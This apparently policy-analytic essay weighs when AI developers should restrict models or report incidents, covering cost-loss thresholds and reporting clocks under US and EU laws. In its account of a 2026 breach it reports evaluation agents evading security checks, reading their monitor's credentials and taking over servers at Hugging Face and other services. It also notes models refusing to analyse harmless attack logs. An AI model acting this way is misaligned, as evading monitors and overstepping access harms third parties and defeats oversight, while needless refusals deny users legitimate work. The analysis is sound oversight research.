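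Users also lose access when safeguards mistake harmless work for an attack. This happened to Hugging Face when two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse its attack logs. Hugging Face had another model it could use, but a defender without one could have lost time. The natural measure of this problem is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Even a filter that wrongly blocked only one in 1,000 would turn away 1,000 requests a day on a service that received a million harmless ones.

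Investigators' time is easier to estimate. The hypothetical monitor described earlier raised 99 false alarms and 9 real ones in 1,000 agent runs. If an analyst needs half an hour to clear each false alarm, that is about 50 hours of work, or 5.5 hours for each real break-in found. If only one run in 1,000 involved a break-in, the false alarms would take about the same time to clear, but that would be roughly 55 hours for each real one found. Monitoring for rare dangers therefore takes many hours per real case even when each alert is quick to check, and analysts who spend nearly all their time on false alarms may start to check alerts less carefully.

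The developer and its customers bear most of the harm from a false alarm, while outsiders bear much of the harm from delay. In 2001 the livestock industry complained about the movement ban, but the tourist trade suffered the largest losses from the epidemic. If OpenAI had warned Services Australia in August and turned out to be wrong, OpenAI would have borne most of the embarrassment. The agency bore the risk of an open flaw for the 34 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore tend to wait too long.

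Lost credibility is the hardest cost to measure. The tornado studies are a poor guide because a regulator or security team has to investigate a warning, which takes far longer than going to a basement. It is also hard to say how often AI warnings have been false. Later evidence clearly supports only one of the precautionary classifications described earlier, the one for Astra. The National Weather Service can check afterwards whether a tornado touched down, but a developer whose safeguards have prevented misuse may never learn whether the model could have helped someone do serious harm.

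## How sure must one be before acting?

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of doing nothing. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. If the probability of danger is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* is more than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

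*GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with AI, traces this "cost/loss model" to 1952. A farmer who can spend $1,000 to save a $20,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. This is the right decision even if there is no frost on most of the nights when the farmer pays.

Doctors reason in a similar way about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some patients are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many doctors would give such a patient anticoagulant drugs if the chance of a clot was as low as 5% to 10%.

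The threshold can be much lower when lives are at stake. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) applies the rule to Auckland, which is built on a volcanic field. If a life is valued at NZ$4.46 million, a one-month evacuation is justified once the probability of volcanic impact reaches about 0.28%, and a three-month evacuation at 0.83%. If a life is valued at NZ$1.8 million, the thresholds rise to 0.68% and 2.05%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how people value the loss and how long they expect the precaution to last.

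How sure someone must be before acting also depends on whose losses they count. If a developer bears all of the loss from a precaution but only a tenth of the loss from inaction, and counts only its own losses, it will demand a probability ten times too high before acting.

### When waiting pays

A developer can often run another test before deciding whether to act. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises doctors to order a test only if the result could change the treatment. A patient with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%, but most doctors would start treatment even at 76%. Similarly, a developer that would restrict a model whatever the next test showed has no reason to wait for the result.

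Even a decisive test may take too long. Suppose a perfect test costs *T*, and a real danger would do harm *D* before the result arrived. Acting at once costs *C*. Waiting costs *T*, plus *D* + *C* if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore cheaper than acting at once if

*pD* + *T* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side is the expected harm during the wait plus the cost of the test. The right side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary precaution. Testing must also be better than ignoring the danger, for which the expected loss is *pL*. Together, these conditions mean that the developer should test first if *p* is between *T*/(*L* − *D* − *C*) and (*C* − *T*)/(*C* + *D*), do nothing if *p* is lower, and act immediately if it is higher. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for medical tests that are imperfect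 and carry risks.

A developer can be less sure of a danger before acting at once if harm builds up faster. Suppose the loss is $100 million, the precaution costs $40 million and the test costs $1 million. If a real danger would do $10 million of harm during the test, the developer should test first at any probability from 2% to 78%. If it would do $50 million of harm, the range shrinks to between 10% and 43%.

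Two simulation studies of animal disease show how much the answer depends on the circumstances. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, modelled a disease spreading among 1,000 farms, where officials could vaccinate only once. On average, the outbreak cost least if they waited 40 days. Some outbreaks died out by themselves in that time, and in the others officials learned how fast the disease was spreading and therefore how many farms to vaccinate.

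*Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* (Smith, Webb and colleagues, 2025) simulated foot-and-mouth disease in American cattle and found little benefit from waiting. It compared adding culling and vaccination in steps as the outbreak grew with starting both at once. The choice made almost no difference in about 97.5% of outbreaks, but in the largest 2.5% the stepwise approach led to more infected farms, even when officials needed only one day to decide on the next step. It was less clear which approach cost more in those large outbreaks, because this depended on whether officials later culled animals that had recovered or been vaccinated.

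The cost-loss rule helps explain the difference. In the first study, vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing one to the disease, so unnecessary vaccination was expensive. In the second, vaccinating an animal cost $6 and culling one cost $255.50. Foot-and-mouth also spreads quickly, and Smith and colleagues suggest that a stepwise approach might still suit slower diseases such as bovine tuberculosis. Both of their strategies banned animal movements as soon as the first case was reported, so the study is not evidence for delaying that step.

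For waiting to be worthwhile, the developer must also learn something from it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) points out that some harms may appear only when people use a technology. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 a year if it is harmless and a net loss of 9 a year if it is harmful, and a year of use reveals which it is. Over two years, a system that nobody can withdraw is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If people can stop using it after the first year, the limit rises to about 18%, because a harmful system would cause only one year of losses, while a harmless one would still bring two years of benefits.

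This is a fair argument against long delays over harms that only real use can reveal. It is weaker in the first days after a detection, when investigators can learn a lot by reading logs and repeating tests while the model is restricted.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model in public use and wants to know whether it could give attackers serious help. The figures in this example are invented. About 2% of comparable models have this dangerous capability. The developer's test correctly flags 90% of models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of models that don't. The developer's model tests positive.

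Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Of these 67 positive results, 18 are correct, so the probability that this model is dangerous is 18/67, or about 27%. The test is fairly accurate, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

If the model is dangerous and the developer does nothing, the loss will be $100 million. Restricting access to approved customers would cost $5 million and prevent half of that loss. Withdrawing the model would cost $40 million and prevent all of it.

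The developer then runs a second test with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first test's. A second positive result raises the probability to about 87%, while a negative result lowers it to 3.7%, still above the original 2%. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, with the lowest in bold.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Do nothing | Restrict access | Withdraw the model |
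|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | **2.0** | 6.0 | 40.0 |
| One positive | 27% | 26.9 | **18.4** | 40.0 |
| One positive, one negative | 3.7% | **3.7** | 6.9 | 40.0 |
| Two positives | 87% | 86.9 | 48.4 | **40.0** |

After one positive result, the developer should restrict access but not withdraw the model. It should withdraw the model if the second test is positive and lift the restriction if that test is negative. The second test is worth paying for because either result would change the decision. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* describes how to value such a test by calculating how much it would improve the expected outcome. Here the second test would reduce the expected cost from $18.4 million to $13.8 million, so a quick one would be worth up to about $4.6 million.

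The jump from 27% to 87% assumes that the tests make independent errors. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that people seldom check this assumption in medicine, and it is doubtful for AI tests too, since the same leaked answers could inflate both scores. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms had a cause that would also produce a false alarm on the second. Two positive results would then mean only a 39% chance of danger, though restricting access would still have the lowest expected loss. A developer therefore learns more from a different kind of test, such as asking an expert to try an attack with the model's help, than from another set of similar questions.

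### A ladder of measures

With more than two measures to choose from, the developer can still pick the one with the lowest expected loss. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, proposes choosing among the UK Met Office's green, yellow, amber and red weather warnings this way. It would involve listing the loss for every combination of warning and weather, then issuing the warning with the lowest expected loss. A developer could prepare a similar list before anything goes wrong. The ladder below is ordered roughly by how burdensome each step is and how hard it is to undo.

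| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Can the developer undo it? | When it is usually worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Storage and some staff time | Yes | After almost any unexplained sign |
| Restrict access | Delays for some users and staff | Yes | At a low probability of danger |
| Notify in private | The recipient's time and some embarrassment | No, but the recipient can check the claim | At a low probability, if the recipient can prevent harm |
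| Pause a deployment | Lost income, and lost service for everyone who relies on the model | Yes, except for the lost time | At a higher probability, or when harm is building up quickly |
| Warn the public | Alarm, lost trust and perhaps a clue for attackers | No | At a high probability, or a lower one if people can protect themselves |

Preserving logs comes first because losing them is irreversible. Without logs, investigators may never find out what a model did, and every later decision will rest on weaker evidence.

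The order can change because the rule depends on the ratio of cost to loss, not cost alone. Private notice needs little certainty when the recipient can fix something the sender can't, as with the flaw in the Medicare portal. But a notice achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to receive reports is different from being able to respond to them.

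Some researchers would set the bar for private notice very low. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each advanced system before release. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. A single positive test could qualify, even if the chance of danger was only 27%.

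Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes a ladder organised by time. Xiyue calls it an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism, and says that the four periods overlap:

- **Hours 0–6:** The developer secures logs, records which versions of the model and tests were involved, restricts access, and keeps what people observed separate from how they interpret it.
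- **Hours 6–24:** The developer writes a preliminary report that ranks competing explanations and states how confident it is in each conclusion. An independent evaluator gets secure access to the evidence and can recommend safeguards before the analysis is complete.
- **Hours 24–48:** More experts assess what happened. Government officials decide whether to halt access, warn other developers or give technical details to the people who maintain affected software.
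- **Hours 48–72:** The public learns whether access has been paused, why there is an investigation, who is running it and when to expect an update. Details that could help someone repeat the attack go only to those who need them.

The proposal puts the early steps in a sensible order, and its rule that the developer should not certify its own account is a good safeguard. A timetable also makes it harder to put off a decision. However, the time elapsed is a poor guide to how likely the danger is. After 48 hours, the developer in the example might have evidence that puts the probability at 87% or at 3.7%, and these call for quite different measures. Waiting until the second day to tell the maintainers of affected software could also be too slow if attackers are already using the flaw. The timetable would work better as a set of deadlines for decisions, with each decision based on the probability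 and the likely loss.

### Objections to the rule

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows the probabilities. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calls estimating them "largely guesswork" even in medicine, where doctors have seen many similar patients. For a new AI capability, there may be no comparable cases.

But the developer doesn't need to know the exact base rate, only to estimate it well enough to choose between measures. In the example, restricting access after one positive test is the best of the three choices for any base rate between about 0.6% and 11.5%. Two experts could disagree by a factor of ten and still recommend the same step. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the developer at least knows to investigate which side the base rate is on.

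Economou and colleagues note that not issuing a warning is also a decision. Similarly, a developer that leaves a model running is in effect judging that the danger is too unlikely to justify a restriction, even if it refuses to estimate the probability.

Another response is to err on the side of caution when estimates are uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers could compare their threshold with either the average estimate of a model's "uplift", the extra help it gives, or the upper end of the plausible range. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' chance of success, the models in the laboratory trial described earlier would pass on the average estimate (1.4 times) but fail on the upper end (2.62 times). Using the upper end gives developers a reason to run larger studies, but it could also hold back many harmless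 models while those studies are under way.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a more theoretical answer, for a regulator that does not know how a company learns about the dangers of its technology or exactly what the company wants. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the company can scale up and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. The regulator then doesn't have to guess what the company privately knows, but still needs probabilities, because the model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

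More seriously, a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, the rule would support a $40 million precaution at a probability of four in a million. Few detections could be shown to be less likely than that to be real.

*L* is only the part of the loss that the precaution would avert. Pausing one model for two weeks might do little to prevent a catastrophe if other developers were about to release similar models. If the pause would avert only one ten-thousandth of the $10 trillion loss, *L* is $1 billion and the threshold rises to 4%. This keeps the rule usable, but the threshold now depends on a fraction that is also hard to estimate.

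*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. The paper reports the loss to customers separately, so it doesn't have to put a price on catastrophe. One policy diverts computing power to safety research and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. With risk and loss stated separately, officials can argue openly about whether the trade is worthwhile, but they still have to choose the cap. The group's example of a cap for each company, 1% a month, would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

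The rule can also go wrong if a temporary measure becomes permanent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the $5 million restriction in the example will last long enough to cost $50 million. Its expected cost is then $14 million, and it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 28%. At 27%, the developer would do slightly better not to restrict the model. The Auckland thresholds show the same effect, since tripling the length of the evacuation tripled the probability needed to justify it.

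The developer should therefore base its estimate of the cost on how long a restriction is likely to last, and decide in advance what would end it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that deciding in stages preserves a real option only if the company has a credible right to choose later and a meaningful decision still to make. By that standard, a restriction with no review date and no agreed test for lifting it is not really temporary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy on similar grounds. The developer promised to pause development in the worst case until a danger had been "mitigated or contained", but did not explain what would count as sufficient mitigation or give an explicit threshold for pausing.

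*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a process with two decisions. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require testing in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited use. After the tests, it must decide whether to release or withdraw the system, so a restriction cannot continue just because nobody has reconsidered it.

Failing to restrict a model can have permanent effects too. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds that the model is dangerous, it cannot recover the copies others have downloaded. Economists call the benefit of learning more before taking an irreversible step "quasi-option value", as the OECD explains. Here it favours delaying publication, even if the restriction might last longer than planned.

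## When should the reporting clock start?

A reporting deadline consists of a length of time and an event that starts it running. A country or company can meet a 24-hour deadline weeks after the first sign of trouble if the 24 hours begin only when it has confirmed what happened, so a 24-hour deadline is not necessarily stricter than a 15-day one.

Suppose a farmer sees blisters on a cow on Monday morning and a laboratory confirms foot-and-mouth disease on Friday morning. If the country has 24 hours from confirmation to notify other countries, it must do so by Saturday morning. Cutting the limit to 12 hours would bring that deadline forward by half a day, while counting the 24 hours from the farmer's suspicion would bring it forward by four days.

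### Deadlines for disease

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets the standards countries use in the animal trade. Under its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, national veterinary authorities must notify the organisation within 24 hours of six kinds of event. These include the first appearance of a listed disease in a country or zone, the return of one that had been eradicated, and a sudden change in how widely or severely a disease is spreading. The authorities then send weekly reports until the disease is gone or stable, followed by a final report.

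The standing text does not specify what starts the 24 hours. It refers to chapters on individual diseases, which mostly define a case by laboratory findings, so a country can reasonably argue that it has nothing to notify until a laboratory reports its results. Countries must also notify WOAH when they have detected an emerging disease, which has no such chapter, but with no limit in hours.

In February 2026 WOAH's standards commission proposed a clearer rule. Its draft chapter, *Notification of Diseases and Provision of Epidemiological Information* (2026), would require notice "within 24 hours of the confirmation". The draft changes nobody's duties until WOAH's members adopt it. The United States left those words unchanged and asked only to add to the sentence that the event must be in an animal host. It objected more strongly to a new duty to send updates on emerging diseases at least monthly,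 arguing that early information is fragmentary and a fixed interval would produce reports with nothing new in them. It suggested twice a year instead.

The new wording would make it much easier to tell whether a country had reported on time, because laboratories date their results. It would also make clear that a country may stay silent while it waits for those results, however strong its suspicion.

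The International Health Regulations start the clock earlier for human disease. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event with the four questions in Annex 2. Under a separate provision, national officials should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the two limits together allow about three days after a report reaches the national level. The assessment is a judgement about how serious and unusual an event is, so an outbreak of pneumonia with no known cause can start the clock. Without the 48-hour limit, officials could postpone the notification deadline by continuing to assess.

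Within countries, the duty to report animal disease usually begins with suspicion. The EU's Animal Health Law requires farmers to tell the authorities immediately if they have any reason to suspect a category A disease. National authorities then have 24 hours from confirmation to notify the European Commission and the other member states. This combination makes sense because the farmer's call brings a vet who can check the animals, while an international notice may lead other countries to stop buying the country's animals.

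Countries often miss even the later deadline. Lin and colleagues (2023) found a median of four days between laboratory confirmation and notification to WOAH, with medians of three days in rich countries and eight in poor ones. Staff and equipment shortages could explain much of that gap, but they can hardly explain why rich countries typically took three times as long as the rules allow. The figures also exclude the time before confirmation, which is probably longer in poor countries too.

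### What starts the clock for AI

The rules for AI developers differ at least as much in their starting events as in their lengths.

| Rule | Time allowed | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | The developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
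| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or facts that support "a reasonable belief" that one has | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | A "critical safety incident", with the same definition | Takes effect in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "without undue delay" | "serious incidents" | Duty since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
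| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | In use; developers choose whether to sign |

Small differences in wording can move a deadline by weeks. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature describes the reporting limit as 15 days "of the incident", but the law counts from discovery. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in up to 54 days after it happened. If the law had covered that event, a 15-day deadline counted from the break-in could have passed more than a month before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Counting from discovery is fairer to the developer, but it gives more time to developers with poor monitoring.

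New York's law changed on a similar point. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she described an agreed amendment that would give developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could have postponed that deadline by not reaching a determination. The text on the New York State Senate website also starts the clock when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This closes most of the loophole, because a court can later look at what the developer knew and when. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the state's 72-hour deadline is also much shorter than California's 15 days.

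Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring developers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

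A separate provision, Article 73, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an "early warning system" for regulators. According to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most severe or widespread cases.

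Article 73 therefore has two clocks. A provider has to report soon after it finds the cause, and has to report when the second clock runs out even if it is still unsure. The International Health Regulations similarly limit the time for assessment. Either design is better than a single clock that starts when the developer reaches a conclusion, because the developer controls when that happens.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

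These deadlines apply only to reportable events, and lawyers still disagree about whether any law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the state laws. Both are at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach did nothing of the kind. The fourth category requires no harm, but it has three elements, and all of them must be present:

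- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour; and
- it happened in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second element is the easiest to establish. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and there is no sign that it designed the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

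The first was doubtful when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Facts published on 26 August make deception more plausible. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and that inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. Evading a security check doesn't necessarily amount to deceiving the developer, but it is much closer to deception than taking a shortcut on a test.

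Arnold and Llerena regard the third element as the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also point out that most improvements in capability increase the potential for harm to some extent. But California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes harm from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. A regulator could reasonably argue that this demonstrated an increased risk of a much worse attack. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents' skill was not yet evidence of catastrophe.

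Of the three laws, only California's was in force at the time. If OpenAI "discovered" the incident on 20 July, when it connected its models with the breach, a report would have been due by 4 August. The facts about the evaded security checks became public 22 days after that, so outsiders could not have judged by the deadline whether the law applied, though OpenAI may have known the facts sooner. The California Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report to legislators on the incidents it has reviewed, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, is due on 1 January 2027.

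In the EU, the argument is mostly about whether the law covers the model and the activity. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that it never released the main model behind the breach, which was internal. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, was also involved. The Act also exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption covers testing.

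The Act is also unclear about how bad an incident must be. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models does not obviously fit its definition of a serious incident, unless the damage to the company's systems counts as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice is clearer because it sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI owed a report under the Code, it was due by 25 July, five days after the company learned of its models' involvement.

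Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The report does not prove that OpenAI was required to file one. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer can file one while disputing that it was required to.

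OpenAI seems to have read the duty more narrowly in other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that its agents used the package repository, but it described the tasks as harmless and said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv adds that OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI did report that incident. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, because it is later and draws on its own contacts with the Commission. But Hennis is right that the takeover of the website, a disused wiki, is hard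 to fit into the Act's definition, and that the Code requires developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks, but not to report them.

The Commission has not ruled on any of this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The investigations may not settle when a developer must report, because the failure Bloomberg's sources mention is inadequate risk assessment during internal research.

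### One breach, several clocks

Even if all these legal doubts were resolved in favour of reporting, the date of the first notice would still depend on which event started the clock. In the Hugging Face breach, at least three events with known dates could have started it.

| Starting event | After 72 hours | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
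| 5 July: the security team opens an incident over an outage | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: staff connect the models with Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. If the clock had started at the latest event in the table, on 20 July, notice would have been due 12 days after the attack even under the shortest limit, 72 hours. If it had started at the alert on 27 June, the 72-hour and 5-day limits would have expired before the attack, and the 15-day limit a day after it. Moving the start from 20 July to 27 June brings the notice forward by 23 days, compared with 12 days for shortening the limit from 15 days to 72 hours.

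An earlier sighting, in late May, would have moved the deadlines into June.

A notice on 30 June might not have prevented the breach. It could have described agents using an improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network, but it could not have named Hugging Face, and a regulator might have filed it with dozens of others. The notice would more likely have helped inside the company, where on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. Somebody senior would presumably have had to approve it, and might have asked why the evaluation was still running.

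Current laws probably would not have required such a notice either. California's only reporting category that doesn't require actual harm still requires both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. An alert about an improvised message board would have been weak evidence of either.

### Report first, or analyse first?

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws have the order backwards. A developer must report if its model deceived it in a way that demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, but in many cases nobody can know whether that happened without an investigation. They argue that the purpose of incident reporting is "to produce that information", so a law should not make having the information a condition for reporting.

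The required content of the reports makes this problem worse. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a New York report must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer with a worrying but ambiguous event therefore has to explain in its first notice why the event meets the legal definition, when it would be easier to conclude that it doesn't.

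They would instead require reports of events likely to change what a government believes about the risks. These could be unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. Because the first report would be short, the requirement could cover many kinds of event. The narrower legal categories would apply only to more burdensome disclosures.

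Early information could also help lawmakers decide when and how to regulate AI. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they respond to AI too soon, and leave society exposed if they wait. They present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating evidence, and say that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A law whose narrow definition produces few reports cannot do that very well.

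The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has a reasonable case for more analysis before reporting. In the first days after an incident, the people who understand it best are also the people trying to contain it. A report due before they finish will either take them away from that work or contain guesses that others may act on. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, on 21 July, did not mention the four other services on which its models had used accounts. An official who treated that statement as complete would have left those services out of the response.

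The Forum also wants definitions specific enough for different companies to apply in the same way. "Likely to change what a government believes" would be too vague, because each company would have to guess what the government already believes. If one developer reported every odd agent run and another reported only break-ins, the first would look more dangerous just because it disclosed more. The survey of national health officials described earlier supports the Forum's view, since officials using the loosely worded Annex 2 correctly identified only about half of the events that did not need notification.

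The Forum's remaining concern is that mandatory reporting could damage voluntary exchange. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If describing a suspicion to other members could start the reporting clock, the companies' lawyers would tell them to share less. A legislature could deal with this by providing that sharing information does not itself trigger a duty to report. But it should not exempt an event just because the developer has told competitors about it, since developers could then use voluntary sharing to avoid mandatory reporting.

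These two positions overlap. Arnold and Llerena accept that most incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, may allow a relaxed timetable, and that the law could require only a simple notice at first where rapid reporting would interfere with containment. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a finished analysis, but companies could send a simple notice without one. The two sides still disagree about near misses and unconfirmed signs, which the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing. Arnold and Llerena have the better argument for the most serious signs, because the 2026 incidents give little reason to expect companies to volunteer them promptly.

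### Reports in stages

A staged report separates what a developer can know on the first day from what it can only know later. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open after OpenAI's first statement, and these fall fairly naturally into the same two groups. A developer can say at once when it noticed the event, whether the harm is continuing as far as it knows, what it has shut down and whether it has told the people affected. It needs longer to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions encouraged the behaviour and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it.

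OpenAI in effect reported on the Hugging Face attack in stages, publishing preliminary findings one day after it made the connection and the full technical report after 37 days. The first statement was incomplete, but it gave defenders some information to use in the meantime and did not prevent a careful account later. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but it shows that a large developer can meet such a timetable.

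Existing laws support this approach to different degrees. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to, so a developer could file three sentences on the fifteenth day and never add to them. The EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report after the incident is resolved. The American objection to WOAH's monthly updates also applies to the Code's schedule, because a developer must file updates even when it has nothing new to report. Developers should have to update their reports promptly when an important fact changes, with a fixed date only as a backstop.

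A quick check before reporting can reduce the volume of reports, which staging does not. Suppose analysts check each of the hypothetical monitor's 108 alerts once before reporting it, with the same error rates as the monitor but errors independent of the monitor's. About 18 alerts would remain, 8 of them real. The regulator would get roughly one false report for each real one, instead of eleven, and would miss about one more real break-in. That seems a good trade, provided the check has its own time limit. If OpenAI had had 48 hours to assess the Medicare intrusion and 24 more to report it, as under the International Health Regulations, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did.

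### Reports that can be withdrawn

A developer may still hesitate to report something that could turn out to be false. The rules for American nuclear plants address this by requiring early notice but allowing retractions. An operator must telephone the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various less urgent events. For most events that need a fuller account, it must also submit a written report within 60 days. If the operator later finds that the event did not meet the criteria, it can retract the telephone notice and explain why. The commission keeps the original notice on its public website, with the retraction added.

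For example, a pump that cools the reactor in an emergency might give an abnormal reading during a test. The operator cannot yet show that the pump would have worked, so it declares the pump out of service and notifies the commission within eight hours. Engineers then take the instrument apart and find that the reading was wrong, and the operator withdraws the notice a few weeks later. The operator did not have to be right when it sent the notice, as long as it honestly described what it knew.

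A similar rule would have suited the RubyGems case, where OpenAI accepted part of the researchers' account but could not confirm an attack. Under a rule that requires confirmation, the lack of it is a reason not to file. With a retractable notice, OpenAI could have reported the allegation and stated which part it accepted and which part it was still checking. It could then have confirmed or withdrawn the second part.

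Retractions would also help fill a gap in the evidence about AI warnings, because a regulator could count how many first notices developers later withdrew. The trigger would be too loose if nine in ten notices proved false, but if developers never withdrew any, they would probably be waiting too long to report. The count would be only a rough guide, since some mistaken notices might never be discovered.

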